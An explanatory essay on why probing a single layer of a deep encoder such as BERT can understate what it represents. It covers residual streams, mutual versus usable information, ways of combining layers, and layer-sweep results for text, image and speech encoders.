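# Why probing one layer can understate what a deep encoder represents, and where

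## Encoders, layers and probes: the background to the argument

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a sentence, an image or a recording, into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other programs can use. A deep encoder does this in a series of layers, each of which computes new vectors from those of the layer below. To find out what these vectors contain, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes the encoder's internal vectors and predicts a known property of the input. Good predictions show that the property can be read from the vectors, but poor predictions are much harder to interpret, particularly when the probe is given vectors from only one layer out of twenty-four.

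### From layer 0 to layer L

Much of this literature studies BERT, a text encoder that Google researchers published in 2018. BERT splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Layer 0 gives each token a vector from a fixed table, so "play" starts out the same in a sentence about baseball as in one about Broadway. Layers 1 to L add the context. BERT is a transformer, like most current encoders, and each transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the sentence, and a feedforward network processes each position on its own. Every layer outputs one vector per position. The larger of the two standard BERT models has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. Counting layer 0, a ten-token sentence therefore yields 250 vectors, 25 for each token.

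Context changes these vectors considerably. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) reports the nearest neighbours of "play" under two methods. With GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, the neighbours were a mix of words such as "played", "player", "game" and "football". With ELMo, the paper's encoder, which has two context-sensitive layers on top of its word vectors, "play" in a sentence about Broadway was close to "play" in a sentence about actors with good roles in a successful play.

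A transformer layer adds its output to each vector it receives. If h(ℓ) is a token's vector after layer ℓ, and F(ℓ) is what layer ℓ computes for that token from the vectors it receives, then h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(ℓ). After L layers, the final vector is the sum h(0) + F(1) + … + F(L). The path that carries the old vector past the layer's computation is called a residual connection.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and point out that whatever one layer writes into it stays there unless a later layer deletes it. They saw hints that some components do this by reading a piece of the stream and adding its negative. Their analysis covers GPT-style language models and leaves out the normalisation steps that rescale the vectors, but BERT does the same addition. For a late layer to lose what an early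 layer carried, some component has to cancel the old content or add so much on top of it that a classifier can no longer pick it out.

### Training a probe

Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) give the example "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", where "brand" should be labelled a noun.

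To probe layer 5 of BERT for parts of speech, a researcher runs sentences with correctly tagged words through BERT, stores the layer-5 vector of each word, and trains a classifier to predict the tags from those vectors. BERT's weights stay frozen. The simplest classifier is linear and computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the vector, W and b are learned in training, and softmax turns the result into a probability for each tag. The score is the share of correct tags on sentences held back from training. The classifier receives only one word's vector at a time, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must have reached that vector through the encoder.

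The encoder must stay frozen, because if it kept learning it could rearrange its vectors to suit the new task. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare their probes to thermometers, which measure the temperature at many places without changing it. According to Belinkov's (2021) survey, *Probing Classifiers*, the idea goes back in language research at least to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict the words' grammatical properties.

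A layer sweep repeats the procedure at every layer, with a new probe each time, and plots the scores against depth. Even in ELMo, which has only two context-sensitive layers, the better layer depends on the task. Peters and colleagues report a tagging accuracy of 97.3 percent from the first layer and 96.8 percent from the second. When they used the same layers to identify the sense in which a word is used in a sentence, the second layer did better, scoring 69.0 out of 100 compared with 67.4 for the first.

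Researchers must also choose where within a layer to attach the probe. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, count eight possible places in a transformer layer. The usual choice is the residual stream at the layer's end, which is what "the activations of layer 5" normally means.

### Why the final layer became the default

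Many researchers probe only the final layer, an obvious choice because its output is what the network passes on. For networks that learn a single task, there is also good evidence for this choice. Alain and Bengio placed probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained each one to predict the same categories as the network itself. The error fell from 94 percent after the first block of layers to 31 percent after the last, decreasing at almost every step. They explain this by arguing that training directly pushes the last layer to make the categories separable by a linear classifier, while earlier layers become separable only as a by-product.

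Here, though, the probes and the network were trained on the same labels. BERT, by contrast, learns by filling in missing words and judging whether one sentence follows another. It never receives part-of-speech tags, so nothing in its training pushes the last layer to be the best one for tagging. Odonnat and colleagues similarly say that the final layer may be optimal for a network with one task but need not be for a model meant to serve many.

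The habit of using only the top layer carried over anyway. TagLM and CoVe, two text encoders that preceded ELMo, passed only their top layer's output to other systems. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean, Arefin and colleagues still describe it as conventional wisdom that earlier layers capture only low-level cues. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) reports that standard practice with frozen image encoders typically uses only the final layer. In November 2026, Odonnat and colleagues also called final-layer probing standard practice and said it is often suboptimal.

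### The argument as Tenney, Das and Pavlick gave it

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) wanted to find the layer of BERT at which a label, such as a part-of-speech tag, becomes predictable. They argued that a classifier on a single layer cannot identify that layer, because information about a word or phrase may be spread across several layers and the encoder may discard information at higher layers. They therefore used cumulative scoring, which gives each probe a layer and all the layers before it.

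The two grounds do different damage, and it pays to take them apart.

Suppose a probe can fully read from layer 2 whether "play" is a noun or a verb, but the encoder has discarded this information by layer 24, its final layer. A probe on the final layer fails, while a layer sweep succeeds because it includes a probe on layer 2. Discarding alone is therefore a good reason to distrust a layer chosen in advance, but not the best score in a sweep.

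Spreading information across layers is a more serious problem. Suppose the layer-2 vector clearly shows which word this is, and so which tags it can take, while the layer-9 vector clearly shows that an article comes just before it but no longer clearly identifies the word. Neither vector alone is enough to determine the tag, but the two together are. Every probe in the sweep then scores low, and even the best one understates what the encoder represents.

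That example depends on the blur. If layer 9 had kept everything readable at layer 2 and added the context, a probe on layer 9 alone would have been enough. Spreading information across layers limits a single-layer probe only where later layers have lost, or made harder to read, something that earlier layers supplied. The first premise therefore depends on a weak form of the second, though the 2019 sentence does not make this clear.

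Tenney, Das and Pavlick cite no evidence for the premise about spreading. For the premise about discarding, they cite *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018), in which Peters, Neumann and colleagues probed language models of several designs at every layer. Tagging accuracy peaked at the bottom layer of a four-layer recurrent network, at the second of six layers in a transformer, and at the third of sixteen in a convolutional network. Peters and colleagues concluded that the top layers specialise in the models' own task of predicting words.

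The fall in probe scores does not show that any information has been discarded. The vector may still encode a tag in a form that a linear classifier reads less well. In that case, usable information (what a restricted family of probes can extract) has dropped, but the information itself has not. All the models in the study also had residual connections, so no layer simply overwrote the one before. "Discard" is also a strong word for tagging, where the drop can be slight. In ELMo, errors rise from 27 to 32 per thousand words.

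### Understating how much, and understating where

Probing a single layer can underestimate both how well a property can be read from the encoder as a whole and the range of layers over which the property is available.

Probing only ELMo's second layer for parts of speech gives a score of 96.8 percent, which understates the amount of information in the encoder by half a point. Probing every layer finds the higher score, at the first layer. But concluding that ELMo keeps parts of speech there understates how widely the information is available, since the second layer serves almost as well. Fixing one error need not fix the other. For example, a probe that takes in all layers at once may recover the full amount without revealing which layers were necessary.

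Tenney, Das and Pavlick wanted to learn whether BERT resolves parts of speech before sentence structure, and sentence structure before who did what to whom. For that they needed the layer at which each kind of label becomes predictable, which can be well below the layer where a sweep peaks. In their experiments, 89 percent of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, before BERT had used any context. A later peak therefore reflects improvement on the remaining 11 percent, cases like "play".

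How much a probe understates an encoder matters when researchers compare encoders, because a poor choice of layers can reverse the ranking. Tenney, Xia and colleagues tested the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT on a set of labelling tasks, including tagging. They gave the probe either the top layer joined to the layer-0 vectors or a learned weighted sum of all layers.

| What the probe received | BERT, 12 layers | BERT, 24 layers |
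|---|---|---|
| Top layer and layer 0, average of all tasks | 84.8 | 84.2 |
| Weighted sum of all layers, average of all tasks | 86.3 | 87.3 |
| Top layer and layer 0, part-of-speech tagging | 97.0 | 96.5 |
| Weighted sum of all layers, part-of-speech tagging | 96.7 | 96.9 |

The larger model looks slightly worse when the probe uses only the top layer, but it is better when the probe uses all layers. The gaps are small, and for tagging they are close to the margin of error. Much of the larger model's lead in the second row also comes from one small and very noisy test of pronoun resolution. Without that test, the 24-layer model's average still goes from about 0.7 points behind to about 0.4 ahead.

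The same mistake may have affected research on whether vision encoders improve with size. Earlier work had found that larger contrastive encoders, which learn by matching images with their captions, did no better on other tasks. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang et al., 2025) trained object detectors on the frozen features of such encoders, layer by layer, at sizes up to about two billion parameters. Performance stagnated at the final layer but kept rising with size at the best layer. The paper suggests that others may have seen no scaling because the useful features sat several layers below the output. The choice of layer cannot be the whole explanation, because the best layer kept improving only with the paper's improved training recipe, and levelled off at around 300 million parameters with the older one. The detectors are also far larger than ordinary probes, but the inference from one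 layer to the whole encoder is the same.

Researchers sometimes infer from a probe's low score that the encoder does not represent a property. Belinkov collects examples of this inference from the early literature. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema wrote in 2018 that low accuracy suggests that the hidden state does not represent the information. Adi and colleagues had been more careful in 2017, allowing that the property might be present but not in a useful form. Tenney, Das and Pavlick similarly warn about their own results that a probe's failure to find a linguistic pattern does not guarantee that the pattern is missing. The case for absence is weaker still when the probe reads a single layer. A low score at layer 24 of BERT applies only to that layer and the classifier trained on it, and leaves the vectors of 24 other layers, counting layer 0, unexamined.

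## What theory allows: lost information and unreadable information

Whether an encoder can spread information across its layers, or discard it in later ones, depends on what "information" means. In Claude Shannon's 1948 sense, a set of layers holds no more information than its earliest layer, and a trained transformer may discard none. Tenney, Das and Pavlick's argument requires the narrower sense of usable information.

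### Mutual information can only stay level or fall

Let Y be the label that a probe should predict. Its entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures in bits how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the encoder. A label that is positive half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is positive a quarter of the time has 0.811 bits. Let Z be a layer's output and H(Y|Z) the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Z. The mutual information is the difference:

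I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

The mutual information between a layer's outputs and the labels depends only on which outputs occur with which labels, not on how much computation it takes to get the labels from the outputs.

After training, an encoder is normally deterministic, so each layer's output is a fixed function g of the output below it. By the data processing inequality, the higher layer then has at most as much mutual information with the label as the lower one. Lecture notes from TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago, prove this case in one chain, given here in the notation above:

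I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z, g(Z)) ≥ H(Y) − H(Y|g(Z)) = I(Y; g(Z))

The second step holds because Z determines g(Z), so also knowing g(Z) adds no information about the label. The inequality holds because keeping only g(Z) cannot make the label more certain.

Thinking about this theorem led Alain and Bengio to their probes. A photograph of the savannah either contains a lion or does not, so the answer holds at most one bit, and no layer can add to the information in the pixels. Yet their probes improved with depth. To illustrate this, they print a lion both as a picture and as a page of hexadecimal digits. They say the digits hold more information, but only the picture would warn a reader of the danger. They also state that every layer has less information than its parent, which is slightly too strong. The theorem implies only that information cannot increase, since g may preserve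 everything relevant to the label.

The theorem also applies only to whole layers, meaning the vectors at all positions together. Most of the probes described so far read one word's vector. That vector at layer 5 depends on more than the same word's vector at layer 4, because attention brings in content from other positions. *InfoFlow* (2026), a theoretical model of transformers, assigns each position the set of input positions whose information is still accessible there. Each set starts with only the position it belongs to and can grow from layer to layer. One word's vector can therefore gain mutual information in deeper layers.

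### Why a set of layers holds no more than its shallowest member

In *The Layer Mystery of VLA*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a consequence of the inequality for probes that read several layers at once. They offer it as a reason why combining layers seldom beat the best single layer in their experiments with robot controllers.

If all positions are included, the outputs of layers 3, 7 and 12 of an encoder together hold exactly as much information about the label as the output of layer 3 alone. Running layers 4 to 12 on layer 3's output produces the other two outputs, so the three together are a function of layer 3's output. By the data processing inequality, they therefore hold no more information about the label than layer 3's output does. They also hold no less, because they include it.

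The proof holds for any choice of layers. Liu and colleagues show that the same equality holds for information about the input that is irrelevant to the label, so by this measure deeper layers add neither relevant nor irrelevant information. A set of layers that includes layer 0 contains exactly the information in layer 0. If probes had unlimited power and read whole layers, a layer sweep would reach its best score at layer 0, and no combination of layers could improve on it. A sweep therefore never misses Shannon information by reading whole layers one at a time.

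The proof treats the layers as a list. A weighted sum of layers is computed from that list, so it may hold less information than the shallowest layer but never more. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover how easily a decoder with limited capacity can extract the information, and that combining layers may still make decoding easier.

The theorem does not seem to apply to probes on a single word. The layer-9 vector for "play" is not a function of its layer-2 vector alone, so the first half of the proof fails, and the two vectors together could hold more information than either one. As before, this is possible only if the later vector has lost information, and there are good reasons to doubt that transformers lose much.

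### A transformer may lose nothing

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, assume that BERT never gives the same vector to two different words in context. They consider this assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so an exact match is vanishingly unlikely. If they are right, a single word's vector in principle identifies the entire sentence it came from, and BERT's output holds exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does.

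In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a GPT-style transformer almost surely gives any two different prompts different final vectors at the last position. For a fixed pair of prompts, consider the squared distance between their two vectors as a function of the model's weights. Every component of the model is smooth enough (real-analytic) that this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. The first case is ruled out because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one. Gradient descent does not lead into that set either, because it cannot map a region of positive volume to a set of zero volume. The researchers found no collisions in billions of comparisons on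 six language models.

The last position's final vector is a function of each layer below it, so the result extends to whole layers. In these models, then, every layer has the same mutual information with any given property of the prompt. A single word's vector in BERT would behave much the same way. If Pimentel and colleagues' assumption already holds at layer 1, the vector's mutual information with the word's tag rises between layer 0 and layer 1 and then stays constant, so plotting it by layer could not show where BERT resolves parts of speech.

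The guarantee covers only text models in which no position uses information from later ones, which excludes BERT, and it assumes exact real numbers. Rounding the numbers coarsely, as quantization does to save memory, can map different inputs to the same vector, and so can giving two vocabulary items the same embedding. Two vectors can also differ by too little for any realistic probe to tell them apart. Even so, when a probe's score falls in the upper layers of a language model, lost information is a less likely explanation than information the probe can't read.

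### Should a probe estimate mutual information?

Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless argued in 2020 that probing should mean estimating mutual information. A probe gives each label a probability, and its average penalty, −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label, can never fall below the remaining uncertainty H(Y|Z). Subtracting this penalty from H(Y) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They concluded that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complicated. Many researchers had preferred linear probes because they worried that a powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the encoder represents. Pimentel and colleagues replied that there is no difference between the two under mutual information.

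Pimentel and colleagues' theorem undermines probing as a way to study BERT. If BERT's output holds exactly the information that the sentence holds, we know the answer to every probing experiment before it starts, and we can learn about language from a perfect probe but nothing about BERT. They drew this conclusion themselves and recommended that future work define how easy information is to extract.

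Their experiments support this. They trained deep probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, fitting 50 models for each estimate, and compared BERT with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context. In theory BERT cannot do worse, because its vectors determine the word and hence the word's fastText vector. But it did better in only five languages, and in Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits. The researchers attribute the negative results to finite training data, which seems right. If so, even their strongest probes measured what a probe could learn from the vectors rather than what the vectors held.

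Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, answered that mutual information is the wrong thing for a probe to measure. An encrypted document and its decrypted version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information puts no limit on the computation needed to extract the topic, even if that includes breaking the code. Similarly, a table that assigns every sentence its own whole number has as much mutual information with any label as BERT does, though nobody would consider the table as useful. In their view, an encoder does work on the input that a simple model reading its output no longer has to do, and a probe should measure the result of that work.

 

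Pimentel later moved closer to Hewitt's position. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) call the earlier conclusion unintuitive and replace mutual information with a measure of how much information a learner can extract after seeing a limited number of examples. The data processing inequality does not hold for this measure, so processing can increase the amount a learner extracts. Extra input can also reduce it. With very little training data, a learner that read BERT's long vectors did worse than one that saw no vectors and relied only on how common each label was.

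### Usable information

The measure that Hewitt and colleagues adopted comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. It starts with a family V of permitted probes, for example all linear classifiers followed by a softmax. The V-entropy of the label given a layer's output Z is the lowest average penalty that any probe in the family can reach:

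H_V(Y|Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f\[Z\](Y)]

Here f\[Z\](Y) is the probability that probe f gives to the correct label after reading Z, E is the average over inputs, and "inf" is the greatest lower bound, which covers cases where probes come ever closer to a value without reaching it. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for probes that receive no input. The V-information, or usable information, is the reduction:

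I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

If the probe family V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues require only that a probe in V be able to ignore its input, which a linear probe does by setting its weights to zero. Usable information is therefore never negative.

Usable information can, however, rise with depth. The proof of the data processing inequality assumes that anyone who knows Z can work out g(Z), but a linear probe cannot do this if g is not linear. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher. Ordinary language-processing functions can extract almost no information about the message's topic from the encrypted text, and decryption makes that information usable. An encoder layer can do the same on a smaller scale by computing something that the probe could not.

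The shallow-layer theorem fails for the same reason. Layer 12 may be a function of layer 3, but a probe that cannot compute this function gains from receiving layer 12 as well. Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to several inputs and proved that adding an input never lowers usable information, since the best probe can always give it zero weight. Information can be spread across layers in the sense that two layers can provide more usable information than either one alone if each makes a different part of the answer readable.

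That guarantee applies to the best probe in the family, which training may not find. With few training examples, a probe that reads more layers may score worse, as Pimentel and Cotterell's results for long vectors suggest.

The amount of usable information also depends on the family of probes chosen. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) estimated how much BERT's layers reveal about the grammatical tree of an English sentence. Their estimate of the mutual information was 31.2 bits for every layer. A probe built like one of BERT's own attention heads extracted up to 28.0 bits, at layer 7, while a more restricted version extracted at most 23. A researcher using only the restricted probe would have missed those five bits and wrongly attributed the loss to the encoder.

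Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) take the idea beyond probing in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They define a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from a dataset, and they too find that computation can create information for such a learner. Their purpose is to choose training data rather than to compare layers.

### Three bits and two layers

A small example shows all of this. Let a, b and c be independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the eight possible inputs are equally likely. Layer 1 outputs (a, b, c). Layer 2 outputs (bc, b, 0), where bc is the product of b and c. The label is positive only when a = 1 and bc = 1, which happens for two of the eight inputs.

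| What the probe reads | Best linear accuracy | Mutual information | Usable information, linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 87.5% | 0.811 bits | 0.311 bits |
| Layer 2 | 75% | 0.311 bits | 0.311 bits |
| Both layers | 100% | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits |

Layer 1 determines the label, so its mutual information with the label equals the label's entropy, 0.811 bits. A linear probe cannot use all of this information. Among the four inputs with a = 1, the label is positive when b = c and negative otherwise, and no straight line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two. A linear probe can therefore classify at most seven of the eight inputs correctly, by identifying one positive input and missing the other.

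Layer 2 has computed bc but lost a. When bc = −1, the label is always negative. When bc = 1, which happens half the time, the label is equally likely to be positive or negative. This reduces the average uncertainty about the label from 0.811 bits to 0.5, so layer 2 carries 0.311 bits of information about it, and no probe of that layer can exceed 75 percent accuracy.

With both layers, the probe adds *a* from layer 1 to *bc* from layer 2. The sum is 2 for positive inputs and 0 or −2 for all others, so a threshold at 1 gives a perfect score. The best result from a sweep would have been 87.5 percent.

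The last column takes one more step to derive, because usable information depends on the probabilities that a probe gives. Reversing the signs of both b and c never changes the label, so a probe on layer 1 has the same penalty if we reverse the signs of its weights on b and c. Averaging the two versions sets those weights to zero, and it never raises the penalty, because the penalty is a convex function of the weights. The best probe on layer 1 therefore uses only a, which provides 0.311 bits. Separately, the two layers provide a total of 0.622 bits, less than the 0.811 they provide together.

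With a different label, usable information rises with depth across the same two layers. If the label is positive whenever bc = 1, both layers have 1 bit of mutual information with it. By the mirror-image argument, linear probes recover 0 bits from layer 1 and the full bit from layer 2.

Layer 2 lost a in the example above, but a layer sweep can fail even when the encoder discards nothing. With the original label, layer 2 could instead output (bc, b, ab). Multiplying ab by b recovers a, and multiplying bc by b recovers c, so both layers have 0.811 bits of mutual information with the label. In terms of these outputs, the label depends on bc and on whether b and ab are equal, which is the same problem as in layer 1 with different letters. A linear probe therefore scores 87.5 percent on either layer alone. It scores 100 percent on the two together, because each layer contains directly a quantity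 that the other contains only as a product.

*How Much is Left?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a real model. The researchers trained linear probes to predict how many tokens Qwen3-4B, a small language model, still had to write while solving school mathematics problems. The error of the single-layer probes fell through the middle of the network and levelled off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. A probe trained on all layers together had a lower error than any single-layer probe. This would be expected if the layers complement each other, but a probe with more inputs may also do better by averaging out noise, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

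### Adding layers up or placing them side by side

The both-layers probe in the example concatenates the two layers' vectors and gives each number its own weight. Scalar mixing instead multiplies each layer's whole vector by one learned weight and adds the results, so the probe receives a single vector the same length as one layer's.

In the original example, the sum of the layers with equal weights is (a + bc, 2b, c), up to scale. Its first number is 2 for positive inputs and 0 or −2 for the rest, so a linear probe again scores 100 percent.

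Now suppose that layer 2 stores −bc instead of bc, which holds the same information and is just as easy to read. Concatenation still reaches 100 percent, because the probe can give that number a negative weight. But with positive mixing weights p and q, the sum is (pa − q·bc, (p + q)b, pc), and no linear probe on it can get all eight inputs right.

To see why, take two inputs that have the same a and bc but differ in the signs of both b and c. Averaging the probe's scores for the two cancels the b and c terms, so the average depends only on the first number in the sum. That number is p − q for the positive pair, p + q for the negative pair with a = 1 and bc = −1, and −(p + q) for the negative pair with a = −1 and bc = 1. Since p − q lies between the other two values, the positive pair's average score lies between those of the two negative pairs and cannot exceed both. The probe must therefore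 get at least one input wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 87.5 percent, which is no better than layer 1 alone.

A negative mixing weight would fix the sum here, but scalar mixing usually passes its weights through a softmax, which makes them all positive. Even if weights could be negative, each layer has only one, which has to work for every number in that layer's vector.

If a probe applies the matrix W to a sum of layers with mixing weights s(ℓ), it computes the sum of s(ℓ)·W·h(ℓ). This is a concatenation probe in which every layer has to use a multiple of the same matrix. A linear probe can therefore read anything from the concatenation that it can read from the sum, but the reverse is false. The more powerful concatenation probe also needs more parameters. For the 24-layer BERT, it needs 25,600 weights per label, while scalar mixing needs 1,024 per label plus 25 mixing weights.

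In *Interface Design for Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Shih and Harwath (2024) suspected that this weakness affects speech encoders, where a weighted sum is the standard choice. They thought unrelated features at the same position in different layers' vectors might "collide" when added. They trained speech recognisers on the frozen layers of HuBERT, a speech encoder, in 13 languages. With an hour of training speech per language, concatenation followed by a learned projection had an error rate of 34.26 percent, against 35.15 percent for the weighted sum. With ten minutes, the weighted sum did better, at 42.85 percent against 43.20 percent, as one would expect if the projection's extra weights need more data to be useful.

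The best method in both cases combined neighbouring layers step by step through small learned filters, with error rates of 33.88 and 41.51 percent. To test whether the extra parameters explained the gain, Shih and Harwath gave the weighted sum a larger recogniser, but it did not improve. The weighted sum still performed best at verifying a speaker's identity with HuBERT and with WavLM, a similar encoder. Shih and Harwath suggest that several layers of these models encode the speaker in much the same way, in which case a more flexible probe would gain little and overfit more easily.

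## Layer-by-layer measurements: scores that peak before the final layer

In layer sweeps, probe scores often rise with depth, peak before the final layer and then fall. The size of the fall varies widely. In ELMo, part-of-speech tagging accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, while in one recent model that accepts speech, a probe's accuracy at identifying the speaker falls from almost perfect to chance. Some encoders show no fall.

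### The 2018 study behind the argument

Tenney, Das and Pavlick cited a study for the premise about discarding in which Peters and colleagues trained LSTM, transformer and convolutional language models on the same billion-word collection. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word and updates a memory at each step. The convolutional network computes each word's vector from a limited window of nearby words.

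The researchers ran three tests on every layer. On the first, tagging, accuracy peaked at one of the lowest layers in each design and ranged from 97.2 to 97.4 percent. That range seems to cover only the best layers, because the second layer of ELMo, also an LSTM, falls below it.

The parsing test divided a sentence into nested phrases. For every run of words, a linear classifier received the vectors of the first and last words, their difference and their element-by-element product, and predicted what kind of phrase the run formed, if any. A second step combined these predictions into a tree. The best layers scored nearly 80 F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed and false phrases, while GloVe's fixed word vectors scored 18.1. In all three designs, the best layer for parsing was at or above the best layer for tagging.

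The third test, matching pronouns to the nouns they refer to, used no trained classifier. In 904 sentences, the researchers picked the preceding noun whose vector was most similar to the pronoun's, after subtracting the average vector of the surrounding phrase. This found the right noun 52 to 57 percent of the time at each model's best layer, compared with 47 percent for choosing the first noun that agrees in number. The best layers were near the top, so the upper layers' lower tagging scores are hard to describe as a general loss of linguistic information.

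Peters and colleagues based their view that the top layers specialise in predicting words partly on scalar mixing weights, which were largest below the top layer in systems for practical language tasks. But these weights are unreliable. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, found that the layer-0 vectors of XLNet, another text encoder, are much shorter than those of its other layers. A probe may give such a layer a large weight only because its vectors are short. The sweep is better evidence, but it shows only that scores fall, not why.

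### Text models since 2018

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) ran sixteen probing tasks and found that the higher layers of recurrent networks were more specialised, while transformer layers did not become steadily more specialised with depth.

The best depth also differs between transformers. Fayyaz and colleagues compared 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. XLNet learns by predicting words in shuffled order, and ELECTRA learns to spot words that a second network has swapped in. The researchers scored each layer by how well a probe could use it to compress the labels. Sending N labels with K possible values takes N·log₂K bits without a probe. With a probe, the sender trains it on a small batch, uses its predictions to encode the next batch, retrains it on both, and so on. Each label then takes −log₂(p)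 bits, where p is the probability the probe gave it. The compression score is the number of bits needed without the probe divided by the number needed with it, so if a probe reduces 10,000 yes-or-no labels from 10,000 bits to 2,500, the layer scores 4. Both quick learning and high final accuracy raise a layer's score.

On five tasks, including pronoun resolution and naming people and places, ELECTRA's high scores were in deeper layers than BERT's, and XLNet's were in shallower ones. ELECTRA is sometimes a partial counterexample to the idea that upper layers are poor places to probe. It is only partial because all three models' scores still fell towards the final layer.

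Skean and colleagues extended the sweep to newer and larger models. They tested the vectors from each layer of several language models, including BERT, Pythia, Llama 3 and Mamba, on 32 tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark for text vectors that includes classification, clustering and reranking. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle.

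They also computed seven measures that need no task labels. Three describe how widely the vectors spread, one describes how sharply the path turns from one token's vector to the next, and three describe how little the vectors change when the text has typing errors added. In Pythia-410M, all seven correlated strongly with task scores across layers.

The main measure of spread is a matrix-based entropy. Let Z be a matrix with one token vector per row, and let pᵢ be the i-th eigenvalue of ZZᵀ divided by the sum of all its eigenvalues. The entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero when all the vectors lie along one line and reaches its maximum, log N, when N vectors have equal length and are at right angles. In Pythia, this entropy dips in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues describe as compression, while in BERT it stays high throughout.

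This compression reflects a change in the geometry of the vectors, which affects how easily a simple probe can read them, rather than a loss of Shannon information. For example, ten vectors of different lengths along one line have a matrix-based entropy of zero, yet a probe can still tell all ten apart. Matrix-based entropy can also rise again in later layers, whereas the Shannon entropy of a whole layer cannot exceed that of the layer below.

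Other work using MTEB places the best layers elsewhere. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scores for most types of task rise from the early to the middle layers, drop, and then recover. The highest scores typically came in the last few layers, though not consistently in the final one. Odonnat and colleagues found the best results at around 50 to 70 percent of the network's depth. The studies used different models and sets of tasks, so their results do not directly conflict, but a middle layer is not reliably the best choice.

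The gain from changing layers can also be small. Odonnat and colleagues tested nine language models on 24 classification tasks. Moving the probe from the end of the final layer to the end of the layer at 60 percent depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points, or about half a point on average. Probing a normalisation step inside that same layer gained 2.4 points over the final layer. Normalisation mostly rescales each token's vector and can hardly add information about the text, yet in these models it affected accuracy more than the change of layer did.

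### Images: the answer depends on the pictures

Skean and colleagues also measured accuracy layer by layer in five image encoders, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy rose all the way to the final layers in ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE. Only AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image in sequence, peaked at intermediate layers. They attributed the mid-depth peak to this step-by-step prediction, known as autoregressive training.

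Autoregressive training cannot be the only cause. Bolya and colleagues' contrastive image encoder is not autoregressive, yet its best general-purpose vectors were also in intermediate layers. Skean and colleagues' own sweep of BERT is further evidence, since BERT is not autoregressive either.

Odonnat and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. They tested 15 image encoders, including versions of ViT and DINOv2, on 18 datasets instead of one. On Quickdraw, a collection of simple doodles, intermediate layers clearly did better than the final layer. This was also true of DINOv3, whose developers had reported that accuracy rises smoothly towards the end of the network. On familiar photographs, moving the probe gained little. Across the datasets, the gain from moving the probe from the end of the final layer to the best position in the network correlated strongly with the average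 error of final-layer probes (a rank correlation of 0.87).

Part of that correlation may arise because a dataset with high error leaves more room for improvement. But the correlation still helps explain the disagreement about DINOv2. A layer sweep on ImageNet tests these encoders on the kind of image they were trained on, so scores that rise up to the final layer there do not show that the final layer is best for other images.

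### Speech: some large falls

The clearest early evidence for speech came from wav2vec 2.0, an encoder that learns to pick the true content of a masked stretch of sound from a set of decoys. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021) compared its layers with acoustic features, phones (individual speech sounds), words and word meanings. With increasing depth, the best match moved from acoustic features to phones, then word identity, then word meaning. The order then reversed, and the upper layers became more like the input again. In a 24-layer version trained on 60,000 hours of speech, word meaning was strongest around layers 14 to 16. Phones were strongest at layer 11 and again at layers 18 and 19, with a dip in between.

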